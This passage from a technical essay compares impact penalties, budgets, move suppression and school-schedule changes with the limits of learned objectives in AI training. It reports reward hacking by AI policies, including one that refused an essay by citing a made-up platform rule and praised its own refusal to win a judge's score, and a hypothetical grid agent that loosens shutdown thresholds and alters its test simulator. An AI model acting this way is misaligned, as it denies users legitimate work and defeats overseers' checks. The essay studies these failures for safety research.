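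That difference depends on how the designer describes the workshop. If the measure also counted idle hours, using up an idle hour would change two quantities as well. Both kinds of growth would then incur a penalty of 2λ per hour, and no weight would give (5, 5).

The range of useful weights also depends on the scale of each quantity. Suppose the measure multiplies changes in upkeep by k, perhaps because it records them in larger units. Taking an hour from upkeep then adds λ(1 + k) to the penalty, and the useful weights run from 1/(1 + k) to 1.

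| Scale of upkeep, k | Weights that give (5, 5) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 to 1 |

In the last row, lowering the weight from 1.01 to 0.99 would change the result straight from no action to no upkeep. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ generally has to convert the units of the penalty into those of the reward. But λ multiplies the whole penalty, so it can't correct the scale of one quantity relative to another. Naiff and Goel repeat the example of the planets' orbits, an extreme case in which the thing people care about has a tiny k. A designer could raise k for upkeep, but only after realizing that upkeep matters.

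The range has an upper end because the penalty also applies to output, which the agent is supposed to change. If the designer exempts output, any weight above 1/k gives (5, 5), so a cautious designer can choose a very large one. Exempting the intended consequences is easy in the workshop, but a real task has many of them, such as the use of materials and electricity to produce output, and as Lindner and colleagues note, nobody can list them all.

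### A budget for impact

A fixed weight on impact has the same weakness as other fixed penalties, which is that the right value depends on how much the agent can gain. Lindner and colleagues mention that λ can also be read as the multiplier on an implied constraint. The designer could write that constraint explicitly and give the optimizer an *impact budget* B:

maximize a, subject to |a − 2| + |b − 5| ≤ B.

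| Budget B | Best plan (a, b) | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5) | 3.97 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | 4.47 |
| 5 | (6, 4) | 4.45 |
| 9 | (8, 2) | 4.24 |
| 13 | (10, 0) | 3.16 |

The plan now changes gradually as the designer changes the budget, and any budget up to about 12.4 leaves the workshop better off than at the start. Even if k is 0.01, when almost no range of weights is useful, any budget up to about 7.7 still leaves the workshop better off. Because the budget limits how far output can grow, it also limits how much the optimizer can take from upkeep, whether or not the measure accounts for upkeep properly. Like any explicit constraint, the budget also keeps working if output becomes more valuable.

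A budget also works better than a penalty when the impact measure levels off as damage grows. In the example with many vases, the relative reachability measure rose by 0.67 for the first broken vase and by only 0.22 for the second. If breaking each vase earns the same reward, a penalty low enough to allow the first break also allows the second. A budget of 0.7 allows only one, because breaking two adds up to 0.89.

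On the other hand, an optimizer will use its whole budget for even the smallest gain. With a budget of 5, the workshop gives up an hour of upkeep even if the extra output is worth almost nothing, whereas a penalty would prevent that trade. A budget also rules out any task that needs more impact than the designer allowed. And it is hard to set when impact is measured in changes in attainable utility instead of hours of labour. The designer would probably have to measure the impact of some acceptable behaviour first.

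The budget also has to apply to each episode. In the corridor, a budget of 0.1 on relative reachability lets the robot push the vase aside but not break it. If the budget applies only on average across episodes, the best policy breaks the vase on one trip in nine.

Neither version fixes a bad measure. If the chemical plant's waste were capped in kilograms, the plant could still use its whole allowance on poisonous waste.

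### Baselines and trust regions

The baseline corresponds to the centre of a trust region. A fixed baseline limits the agent's total drift, while a moving one limits only how far the agent can drift in each step.

Suppose the workshop runs for many days and earns its output every day. With a fixed baseline and a weight of 0.8, the penalty for lost upkeep recurs daily, so the plan stays at (5, 5). If the designer compares each day's plan only with the previous day's, moving an hour from upkeep to output incurs a single penalty of 1.6 and earns 1 every day afterwards. The total gain exceeds the penalty by the second day. With a weight of 10, the gain would take 20 days to match the penalty, but an optimizer that expects to run for longer still ends at (10, 0). A daily budget of one unit only delays this result, by a total of 13 days. To prevent the drift, the designer would have to penalize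 each change for all the days it will last, which requires predicting its later effects.

A stepwise baseline moves after every step, whether or not that step did any harm. The centre of a classical trust region also moves, but only after the algorithm has evaluated the real objective and accepted the step.

### Auxiliary goals and uncertainty sets

The auxiliary goals in AUP resemble an uncertainty set because they stand for things that someone might want. They protect only what they track. If none of them depends on upkeep, the agent can use up all the upkeep without penalty, just as the robust optimizer did when its uncertainty set covered only the value of output. Lindner and colleagues note that a designer can choose auxiliary goals to reflect what people value, but then has to specify those values across every possible state, which is the original problem.

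Robust optimization considers the worst case in its set, whereas AUP adds up the changes. With 30 auxiliary goals of equal value, an action that makes one impossible and doesn't affect the others has a penalty of 1/30, while an action that lowers all 30 by 4 per cent has a larger penalty. A worst-case version of AUP would treat the first action as far more serious, but with many randomly chosen goals, almost anything the agent did would ruin one of them, so it might never act.

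### Move suppression in predictive control

Control engineers have penalized change for decades, though in a much narrower set of variables than the state of the world. Badgwell and Qin (2002), in a survey of industrial predictive control, describe the typical objective as a penalty on predicted errors plus a penalty on movement of the manipulated variables, the valve and heater settings that the controller adjusts. The second penalty, known as *move suppression*, makes the controller less aggressive, which helps when its model of the plant is imperfect.

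The result depends on the reference setting with which the controller compares each setting. Suppose a heater warms a tank by 1°C per unit of power, the power starts at zero, and the tank should become 10°C warmer. At each step, the controller chooses the power u that minimizes the squared temperature error plus the squared distance of u from the reference setting.

| Reference setting | Power at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Final power |
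|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| The previous setting | 5, 7.5, 8.75, 9.4 | 10 |

With a fixed reference, the tank stays 5°C too cold forever, a gap engineers call *offset*. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) explains that offset arises when the desired input and the desired output are inconsistent, so the controller has to compromise between them. Penalizing only the change from the previous input avoids the problem, because that change is zero once the system has settled. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses this property to motivate the method.

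Offset is a fault in a heater, but an impact regularizer with a fixed baseline relies on it to keep the agent short of the proxy's optimum. Ordinary move suppression would still take the workshop to (10, 0), but slowly, which would help only if someone was watching and could intervene on the way.

Engineers also combine a penalty with a budget. APMonitor's *Dynamic Control Tuning*, a guide to an optimization and control package, lists one setting that penalizes movement and another that caps how far a variable can move in each cycle. The cap prevents a sudden large move even if the penalty's weight is too low.

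Too much suppression makes a controller nearly inactive, like an agent that does nothing. In *MPC Penalties*, a discussion on a forum for users of Emerson's control systems, one contributor recommends changing the weight by a factor of two at a time and watching the result. If the weight is too large, the variable seems "almost dead".

A controller can also stall without a large penalty. APMonitor's *APM.MV_DCOST_SLOPE* describes "controller procrastination", which can occur when the target is a range rather than a single value. Moving now and moving one cycle later can then score equally well. The controller plans to move later, then makes the same plan again in the next cycle. Increasing the penalty for moves later in the plan fixes this by making it better to act now than to wait. An agent with an impact penalty could get stuck in the same way if its objective gave it no reason to prefer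 finishing sooner.

### The Boston school start times

Schedulers have to decide how much to penalize change when people have already arranged their lives around the current plan. In 2017 Boston Public Schools worked with researchers at MIT on new start times. Many schools shared buses, so changing one school's hours affected the routes of others. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2018) describe the method in *From School Buses to Start Times*. Each possible start time for a school has a cost, and pairs of schools have further costs that depend on how well they can share buses. The optimizer minimizes a weighted sum of these costs.

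The district's main aims were to start high schools after 8 a.m., let young children out before 4 p.m., give priority to schools with many special-education students, and save money on transport, while treating communities fairly. Limiting disruption to families was not one of these aims. The technical appendix lists a penalty for changing a school's current start time among the options the researchers explored with the district, but it doesn't give the weight, if any, this penalty had in the chosen plan.

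The district's survey may also have missed the issue. The district asked parents and staff to score each start time from 7:00 to 9:30, but did not ask how much they would mind a change. At one school that started at 7:30, only 17 per cent of parents named that time as their favourite. That result would make a change look like an improvement for most families, even if many had arranged their working day around 7:30.

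The plan would have served its stated aims very well. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that it would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74 to 6 per cent and saved the district another $12 million a year. But 85 per cent of schools would have had new start times, with a median change of one hour. According to the paper, the district abandoned the plan because the size of the change provoked opposition.

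Some changes were much larger than the median. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 17 elementary schools faced a shift of two hours or more, and that nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan. The Boston NAACP and other civil-rights groups objected that parents in low-wage jobs could not easily rearrange their work or pay for extra childcare. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, said that no school should have to change its start time by more than an hour from one year to the next.

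Wu's proposal is a budget with a moving baseline. A school whose start time was due to move two hours would have taken two years to get there, giving families time to adjust or object. A penalty that grew with the square of the change could also have discouraged the largest shifts, since moving one school by two hours would count as much as moving four schools by one hour each. A fixed penalty for any change, whatever its size, would instead favour large changes at a few schools.

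Joi Ito, who had opposed the researchers' plan, gives a similar diagnosis in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* after meeting them. He writes that they could have added constraints to prevent outliers, such as schools finishing at 1:30 p.m. They had expected some families to be unhappy but were not prepared for so much anger.

Ito also gives a reason to be wary of protecting the current plan. The researchers showed him a photograph in which nearly all the protesters were white, although about 15 per cent of families in the school system were white. Most of the existing start times dated from 1990, and Bertsimas and colleagues found that elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) notes that the new plan would have spread the desirable times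 evenly across the major racial and ethnic groups. A heavy penalty on change would have preserved the old inequality along with people's routines. Impact regularizers likewise favour the present state of the world, even where people would not choose it.

Boston's failure may not be due only to putting too little weight on disruption. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) attributes it to stakeholders feeling excluded from the process. Arthur Delarue, one of the MIT researchers, later told UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches, that letting people who know the district explore the options matters more than optimization. He took that approach in San Francisco with two colleagues, Lian and Martin. Their paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, reports that the district updated the schedules of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved over $5 million a year.

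San Francisco's success shows that a district can change every school's schedule without the plan collapsing. But its pupils had been learning from home during the pandemic, so the change disturbed fewer daily routines, and a new state law required later starts anyway. The comparison can't separate the effect of better consultation from that of weaker attachment to the old timetable.

Saint Paul, Minnesota, took smaller steps. According to Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later*, the district tried a later start at one high school in 2015, saw encouraging results and added a second. In 2016 it approved changes for most schools, to take effect after a transition of at least two years. This is close to a trust-region method, because the district checked the real outcome before taking a larger step. But the district could learn little from two high schools about earlier starts for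 young children, which about half of families had opposed.

### The methods side by side

The last four rows of the table cover methods that penalize or limit change itself.

| Method | What the designer must name in advance | What someone must measure | Where the optimum ends up | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint with back-off | The quantity and its limit | The quantity and its fluctuations | At the limit, less the margin | The harm moves to a quantity nobody listed |
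| Penalty on a named quantity | The quantity, the form of the penalty and its weight | The quantity | At a limit or where the penalty begins if linear, often in between if quadratic | The weight is wrong, or becomes wrong when circumstances change |
| Trust region with a check | The first radius and the standard for accepting a step | The true objective after each step | Where no further step passes the check | The check is too expensive or overlooks the harm |
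| Robust optimization | The uncertainty set, and a reference level if the objective is uncertain | The data behind the set | At the plan with the best worst case | The truth lies outside the set |
| Impact penalty | The baseline, the measure of change and the weight | The state of the world, and often what would have happened without the agent | At no action, at harmless gains only, or at the proxy's corner, depending on the weight | The measure does not track harm, or the useful range of weights is too narrow to find |
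| Impact budget | The baseline, the measure of change and the total allowed | The same as for an impact penalty | At the edge of the budget, if more impact would raise the proxy | The agent uses the whole budget for a trivial gain |
| Move suppression | The controller's inputs and a weight for each | The previous inputs | Usually where it would have been anyway, but later | The controller reacts too slowly, or reaches a bad optimum gradually |
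| Limit on departure from the current plan | The current plan and the largest change allowed | The difference between the two plans | Near the current plan, or further away each time if the limit is renewed | The faults of the current plan survive |

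## Where the analogy fails for learned objectives

An engineer who limits a reactor to 200°C relies on several usually unstated assumptions, each of which can fail when training produces the constraint, the objective or the agent itself. The engineer assumes that a thermometer measures the temperature, that the plant has a fixed list of variables, and that the solver reaches the optimum of the objective the engineer wrote. The engineer also assumes that if the temperature exceeds the limit for a minute, the operators can bring it back down and widen the margin.

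### A cost model is another proxy

No instrument measures how harmful a paragraph is, so developers who want to limit harm train a model to estimate it. In a method called Safe RLHF, people compare responses separately for helpfulness and for harmfulness. A reward model r learns from the first set of comparisons and a cost model c from the second. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes, the language model then trains to

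maximize E[r(x, y)], subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where x is the prompt, y the response and d the limit. This is the delivery robot's problem again, except that a neural network now estimates the damage to the grass. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that nothing guarantees that the trained model will meet even this limit. A model that does meet it has a low estimated cost, and the harm is low only if the estimates are right.

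Back-off can absorb a thermometer's errors because they don't depend on which plan the optimizer prefers. Suppose a learned model replaces the reactor's thermometer, its errors have a standard deviation of 2°C, and the engineers keep their back-off of 6.2°C. Only one reading in a thousand is too low by more than that. But if an optimizer can choose among 1,000 plans for running the reactor, each with its own independent error, the chance that the model's reading is more than 6.2°C too low for at least one of them is over 60 per cent. If running hotter improves the optimizer's score, it will tend to pick such a plan.

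Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied this effect in a common setup where a language model generates N responses, a safety model rejects some of them, and the system returns the remaining response with the highest learned reward. In their toy version, 39 per cent of responses are safe and accepted, 1 per cent are unsafe but accepted, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The unsafe responses have a much lower true reward, but the reward model's errors on them are five times as spread out as its errors on safe ones. As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the chance of returning an unsafe response rose from 2.3 to 99.96 per cent and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20, even though the filter's accuracy stayed the same.

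Real models showed a weaker effect. Wachi and colleagues drew up to 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used a separate classifier to judge safety. The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1 per cent with one draw to 13.4 per cent with 256. With a different reward model and the same filter, it fell to 6.8 per cent. In both cases, about 1.6 per cent of the returned responses were unsafe because no safe one had passed the filter. The difference came from how often an unsafe response outscored the best safe one.

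A learned constraint doesn't always fail under search, but its average accuracy is a poor predictor of whether it will. If one response in 10,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe response, a search that picks the highest-scoring response that passes the filter from 30,000 draws will return an unsafe one 95 per cent of the time.

A limit on how far selection may depart from random choice among the accepted responses does help. If κ is the unsafe share of those responses and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from random choice, Wachi and colleagues prove that the unsafe share of the output is at most

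κ + √(χ²κ(1 − κ)),

however many responses the system draws. With κ at 2.5 per cent and a divergence of 1, this is 18 per cent. The limit can't remove unsafe responses that the filter has already let through. It can also cost something when the reward model happens to rank well. With the second reward model, the limited method returned unsafe responses 8.7 per cent of the time, more than the 6.8 per cent from plain selection.

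Training can exploit a learned evaluator more thoroughly than selection does. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold" judge that scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then trained language models against the smaller judges. When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, most of the language models eventually earned the top score from the judge they were trained against, while their gold scores collapsed. Increasing the size of the smaller judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

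With small judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold scores rose as well. When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that one policy, asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, had refused by citing a made-up platform rule against writing essays. It then added a note praising its own refusal. They inspected more than 100 of the policy's responses, and all of them used this strategy. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but the judge still missed it. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the same policy beat the baseline model about 90 per cent of the time.

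Testing the judges before training would not have revealed the difference. On ordinary responses, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning agreed with the gold judge about equally well (88 and 86, where 100 is perfect agreement). But training with the first judge produced a policy that the gold judge rated poorly, while training with the second produced a policy that the gold judge rated higher than it deserved.

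The usual remedies from instrumentation only partly help. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that using several reward models together reduces overoptimization but doesn't eliminate it. A second evaluator can at least reveal a divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between training steps 320 and 460, while its rating from a reference model fell from 803 to 502. The reference is also a model, so these figures don't establish that people would have liked the responses less.

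Back-off is still useful with a learned cost, but the designer has to estimate the margin from the optimized policy's own behaviour and repeat the estimate as optimization continues. The designer also has to check that behaviour with a measure the policy has not learned to fool during training. For rules that a program can verify, such as a ban on deleting files, the designer again has a measurement almost as reliable as a thermometer reading.

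### Effects outside the agent's description of the world

A hazard study can go through a plant section by section because the drawings show every section. No such drawings show everything an agent can affect by browsing the web, sending messages and running code. Impact regularizers don't need a list of harms, but they still compare states using some description of the world, so the comparison also leaves out the cat that was missing from the robot's model.

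A language model contains information about cats, and about far more than any engineer would list. *LCO* (2026) builds on this idea with an agent that pursues a proxy objective and, at each step, pays a penalty for the potential side effects of its action. This improves on a handful of hand-written features, but the penalty can include only the effects that a person or system has estimated. Philosophers call this difficulty the *frame problem*. Almost anything could turn out to be relevant to an action, and no one can check everything. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) illustrates the problem with an open-ended list of what a machine devoted to a single utility function would have to consider, including rust, sunspots, nesting birds and burrowing rodents.

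Designers can instead restrict what the agent is able to touch. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool declares its effect:

| Effect | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Computes only | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Reads | Find events in a calendar | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
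| Writes, correctably | Move an event | Read the current state first |
| Destroys | Delete an event, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user's approval |

Sending an email counts as destructive because nobody can undo what the recipients learn from it. Each tool's definition also lists the resources it reads and writes. A program can then replay the agent's actions and check whether the agent followed the rules, without a learned judge. This restores both the fixed list of variables and the instrument, and it takes a few lines per tool.

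Training on these data raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success from 53 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of task, and from 74 to 83 per cent in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. The habit of asking before a destructive action transferred less well. When the model couldn't see the declarations, it tied the habit to particular tool names and lost much of it in the shop. Including the declarations in the tool descriptions helped only a little. A designer who depends on the confirmation rule should therefore enforce it in software rather than leave it to the model.

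The declarations cover what a call does to the calendar or the mailbox, but not what a recipient does after reading the email. They are also almost useless for a tool that runs arbitrary code, since such a tool can perform any action. The preference for hard limits on inputs still carries over from process control, because a designer can often list what an agent is allowed to do, even if they can't list everything it could affect.

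### When the agent learns a different goal

A predictive controller solves its optimization problem again every minute, with the constraint included each time. A penalty in a training reward shapes the policy during training, but most systems don't compute it afterwards, so in deployment only what the policy learned from the penalty protects the vase.

The policy may have learned a goal other than the intended one. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue such a goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts the standard example, a video game called CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran past the coin and stopped at the end. In another environment, agents used keys to open chests, and there were twice as many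 chests as keys during training. When keys were plentiful instead, the agents collected all of them, although half were useless. They maximized the number of keys they held, which no one had set as the goal.

Side-effect penalties have the same weakness. Suppose that every vase in training stands on a table. A robot that keeps away from tables then avoids the penalty just as well as one that keeps away from vases, and a heavier penalty doesn't favor either one. In a house with a vase on the floor, the robot that avoids tables may walk into it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this *goal-environment ambiguity* and proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in other environments.

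A few contrary examples in training may not be enough to prevent a system from learning the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 of every 100 training mazes, and returns range from 0 to 1. The average return of a mouse that always runs to the corner is then at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the best return may therefore produce this mouse, which would fail every time if the cheese were always elsewhere in deployment.

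Their remedy comes from robust optimization. An adversary chooses the training mazes with the largest regret, which is the gap between the mouse's return and the best possible return in the same maze. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese out of the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. A policy within 0.01 of the smallest worst-case regret loses at most 0.01 in any mixture of the available mazes. In experiments, existing training methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, though some agents still learned the wrong goal.

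The guarantee holds only if training can include the revealing situations and the reward is correct in them. For example, an adversary could put vases on the floor only if the simulator has vases.

How agents generalize also depends on the order of their training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to reach one or two goals in turn, such as a red cross and then a black diamond. They then tested each agent in mazes containing pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. Using one score per object, they correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage, agents still valued features they had learned to value in the first, even if those features were not part of the second goal. When the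 two goals shared a feature, agents learned less about the second goal's new features.

These were small networks in toy mazes. If the same holds for large models, a safety penalty added late in training may modify the goals learned earlier but not replace them. Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the method doesn't address "inner alignment", the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on.

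Training may even teach a policy about the checker instead of the harm. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) proposes measuring this in coding models by separately testing three abilities: judging whether their solutions are correct, predicting what the automatic tests will accept, and identifying ways to exploit the difference.

An engineer's answer would be to keep the constraint in the control loop. The low-pressure controller on the oil well still closes the valve if another controller signals to open it, for whatever reason. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly concludes that robots need protection at run time because policies trained under constraints may still propose unsafe actions. Such a safeguard doesn't depend on the objective the policy learned, as long as the policy can't disable or deceive it.

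### When training stops short of the optimum

The prediction of corner solutions assumes that the optimizer reaches the optimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls the corresponding belief about machine learning the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* and gives three reasons why it fails. The network may be unable to represent the best policy, the training data may differ from the world, and training may end before it finds the best policy available. A mismatch in the data can change the goal the policy learns, as it did in CoinRun. The other two errors leave the policy short of the optimum, which may be good, as it was for the workshop until the last minutes of upkeep were cut.

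Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues more radically that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training reinforces the routines it just used to recognize rubbish and move its arm. Training reinforces thoughts about reward only if the robot was having such thoughts and acting on them. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world, such as PPO.

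Turner argues that training's selection of high-reward policies doesn't show that a trained agent aims to maximize reward, because training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, such as putting rubbish in bins. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about other things. Theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy don't show that a real agent will maximize reward either, because they require far more exploration than it could survive. Turner concludes that any argument that assumes an agent maximizes its reward needs separate support for that assumption.

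Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to beat simply trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Other commenters narrowed the disagreement to how often the action that earns the most reward in training differs from the one that best completes the task. A reward-seeking policy has no advantage if the two never differ. But if human raters are often slightly wrong, as is usually the case with learned rewards, a policy that reasons about what the raters will like gains a little on almost every episode.

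A policy can also approach a corner without pursuing reward. In the workshop, every hour moved from upkeep to output raises the proxy, so training strengthens whatever habit caused the shift. Turner's argument means we needn't assume a scheming optimizer, but the training pressure remains. That pressure is limited because training can reinforce only what the policy tries. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gives a clear example, using a judge of mathematics answers that the researchers built to accept any answer outside the required box. A policy they had seeded with such answers exploited the judge from step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. An unseeded policy produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge.

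More training gives a policy more chances to find a loophole. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, probably because the policies had then found the fake refusals. Search can have the same effect without further training. A commenter on a later essay, *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong*, pointed out that systems like AlphaGo, which look ahead through possible moves, do maximize reward directly, and expected future AI to combine such search with learned habits. Turner agreed with several of the points. Choosing the best of N responses is about the simplest form of search, and in Wachi and colleagues' toy problem it alone made a rare fault nearly certain.

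Stopping early is therefore still a sound method, but a designer shouldn't treat an optimizer's weakness as a planned margin. Nobody chose that margin, and it shrinks whenever someone trains the model for longer or lets it search more widely. A constraint that held before such a change needs testing again afterwards.

### Irreversible harm

Plant engineers set a back-off by watching how often the temperature crosses the limit. A Lagrangian multiplier likewise rises only after a violation. Both methods therefore work only where violations are tolerable. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens in fewer than one episode in 1,000, a designer needs about 3,000 episodes without one. A failure that destroys the plant also ends the experiment, so the designer cannot use it to adjust the back-off or the multiplier.

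*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) allows an agent to perform badly while it learns but requires it to meet its safety constraint in every episode. To account for what the agent doesn't know, the method considers a set of plausible models of the environment, much like the uncertainty sets of robust optimization. It also assumes known bounds on how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs can change. An engineer can often supply such bounds for a robot arm, but nobody has them for the effects of an agent on the internet.

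*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes further and calls for a fixed limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI, because no one can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful, and losing control of a capable system may be irreversible. This argument supports caution about increasing capability, but developers can't know where to set the limit without knowing where the harm begins.

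### How much a safe objective would have to specify

If people can't learn from catastrophes, they have to write beforehand an objective that avoids them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, published in March 2026 by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, estimates how much information that would take. In the model, a designer has a true reward for every possible outcome and gives the agent a fixed proxy reward. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it.

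A catastrophe is an expected true reward below some threshold V that lies between two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy that contains no information about the environment or about what people want. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward from a skilled agent that maximizes a reward containing no such information. That agent would rearrange the world into some arbitrary state, which is probably much worse.

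According to the main theorem, a proxy that keeps the agent at or above V must carry at least

(1/p)·D(V‖v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which good outcomes will be possible, and so has to describe many.

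Suppose V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, which makes D about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of human judgement but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues estimate millions or billions of terabytes because they suppose that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes. But D grows only with the logarithm of how rare good outcomes are, so it reaches terabytes only if good outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Good outcomes could be that rare when an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. But describing one such record exactly takes more information than picking out an acceptable one, since most of the details may not matter.

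The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is terrible tells the designer nothing about a nearly identical blackout. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into known clusters that share a reward. The designer then needs to cover only the clusters, not every outcome, and p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a cluster, which would normally be higher. The paper argues that this would hardly help, but it assumes a world without chance in which similar outcomes are either all attainable or all out of reach. Both theorems also assume that what is attainable is unrelated to what is good.

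The model's agent is also a perfect maximizer, and the evidence on trained policies gives reason to doubt that trained agents are. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when a system is safe once its training has ended and its parameters are fixed. For today's agents, then, the result is a warning about what more capable optimization could do, but it doesn't predict what a particular system will do.

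One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages rare and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which leaves the grid vulnerable to a catastrophic blackout. The designer could easily add a rule against this behaviour after seeing it, as Dantzig did with bouillon. But there are too many possible failures to rule out one at a time, and some would leave no one able to add the next rule.

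The theorem covers only objectives that are fixed in advance and reward outcomes. It therefore doesn't apply to two engineering habits: revising the objective while watching the agent, and writing rules about actions. A rule against changing a shutdown threshold without approval would have stopped the grid agent. An engineer could write that rule before any blackout, because people who run grids already know the action is dangerous. The rule would not stop an agent that caused the same blackout through a series of changes that each looked routine.
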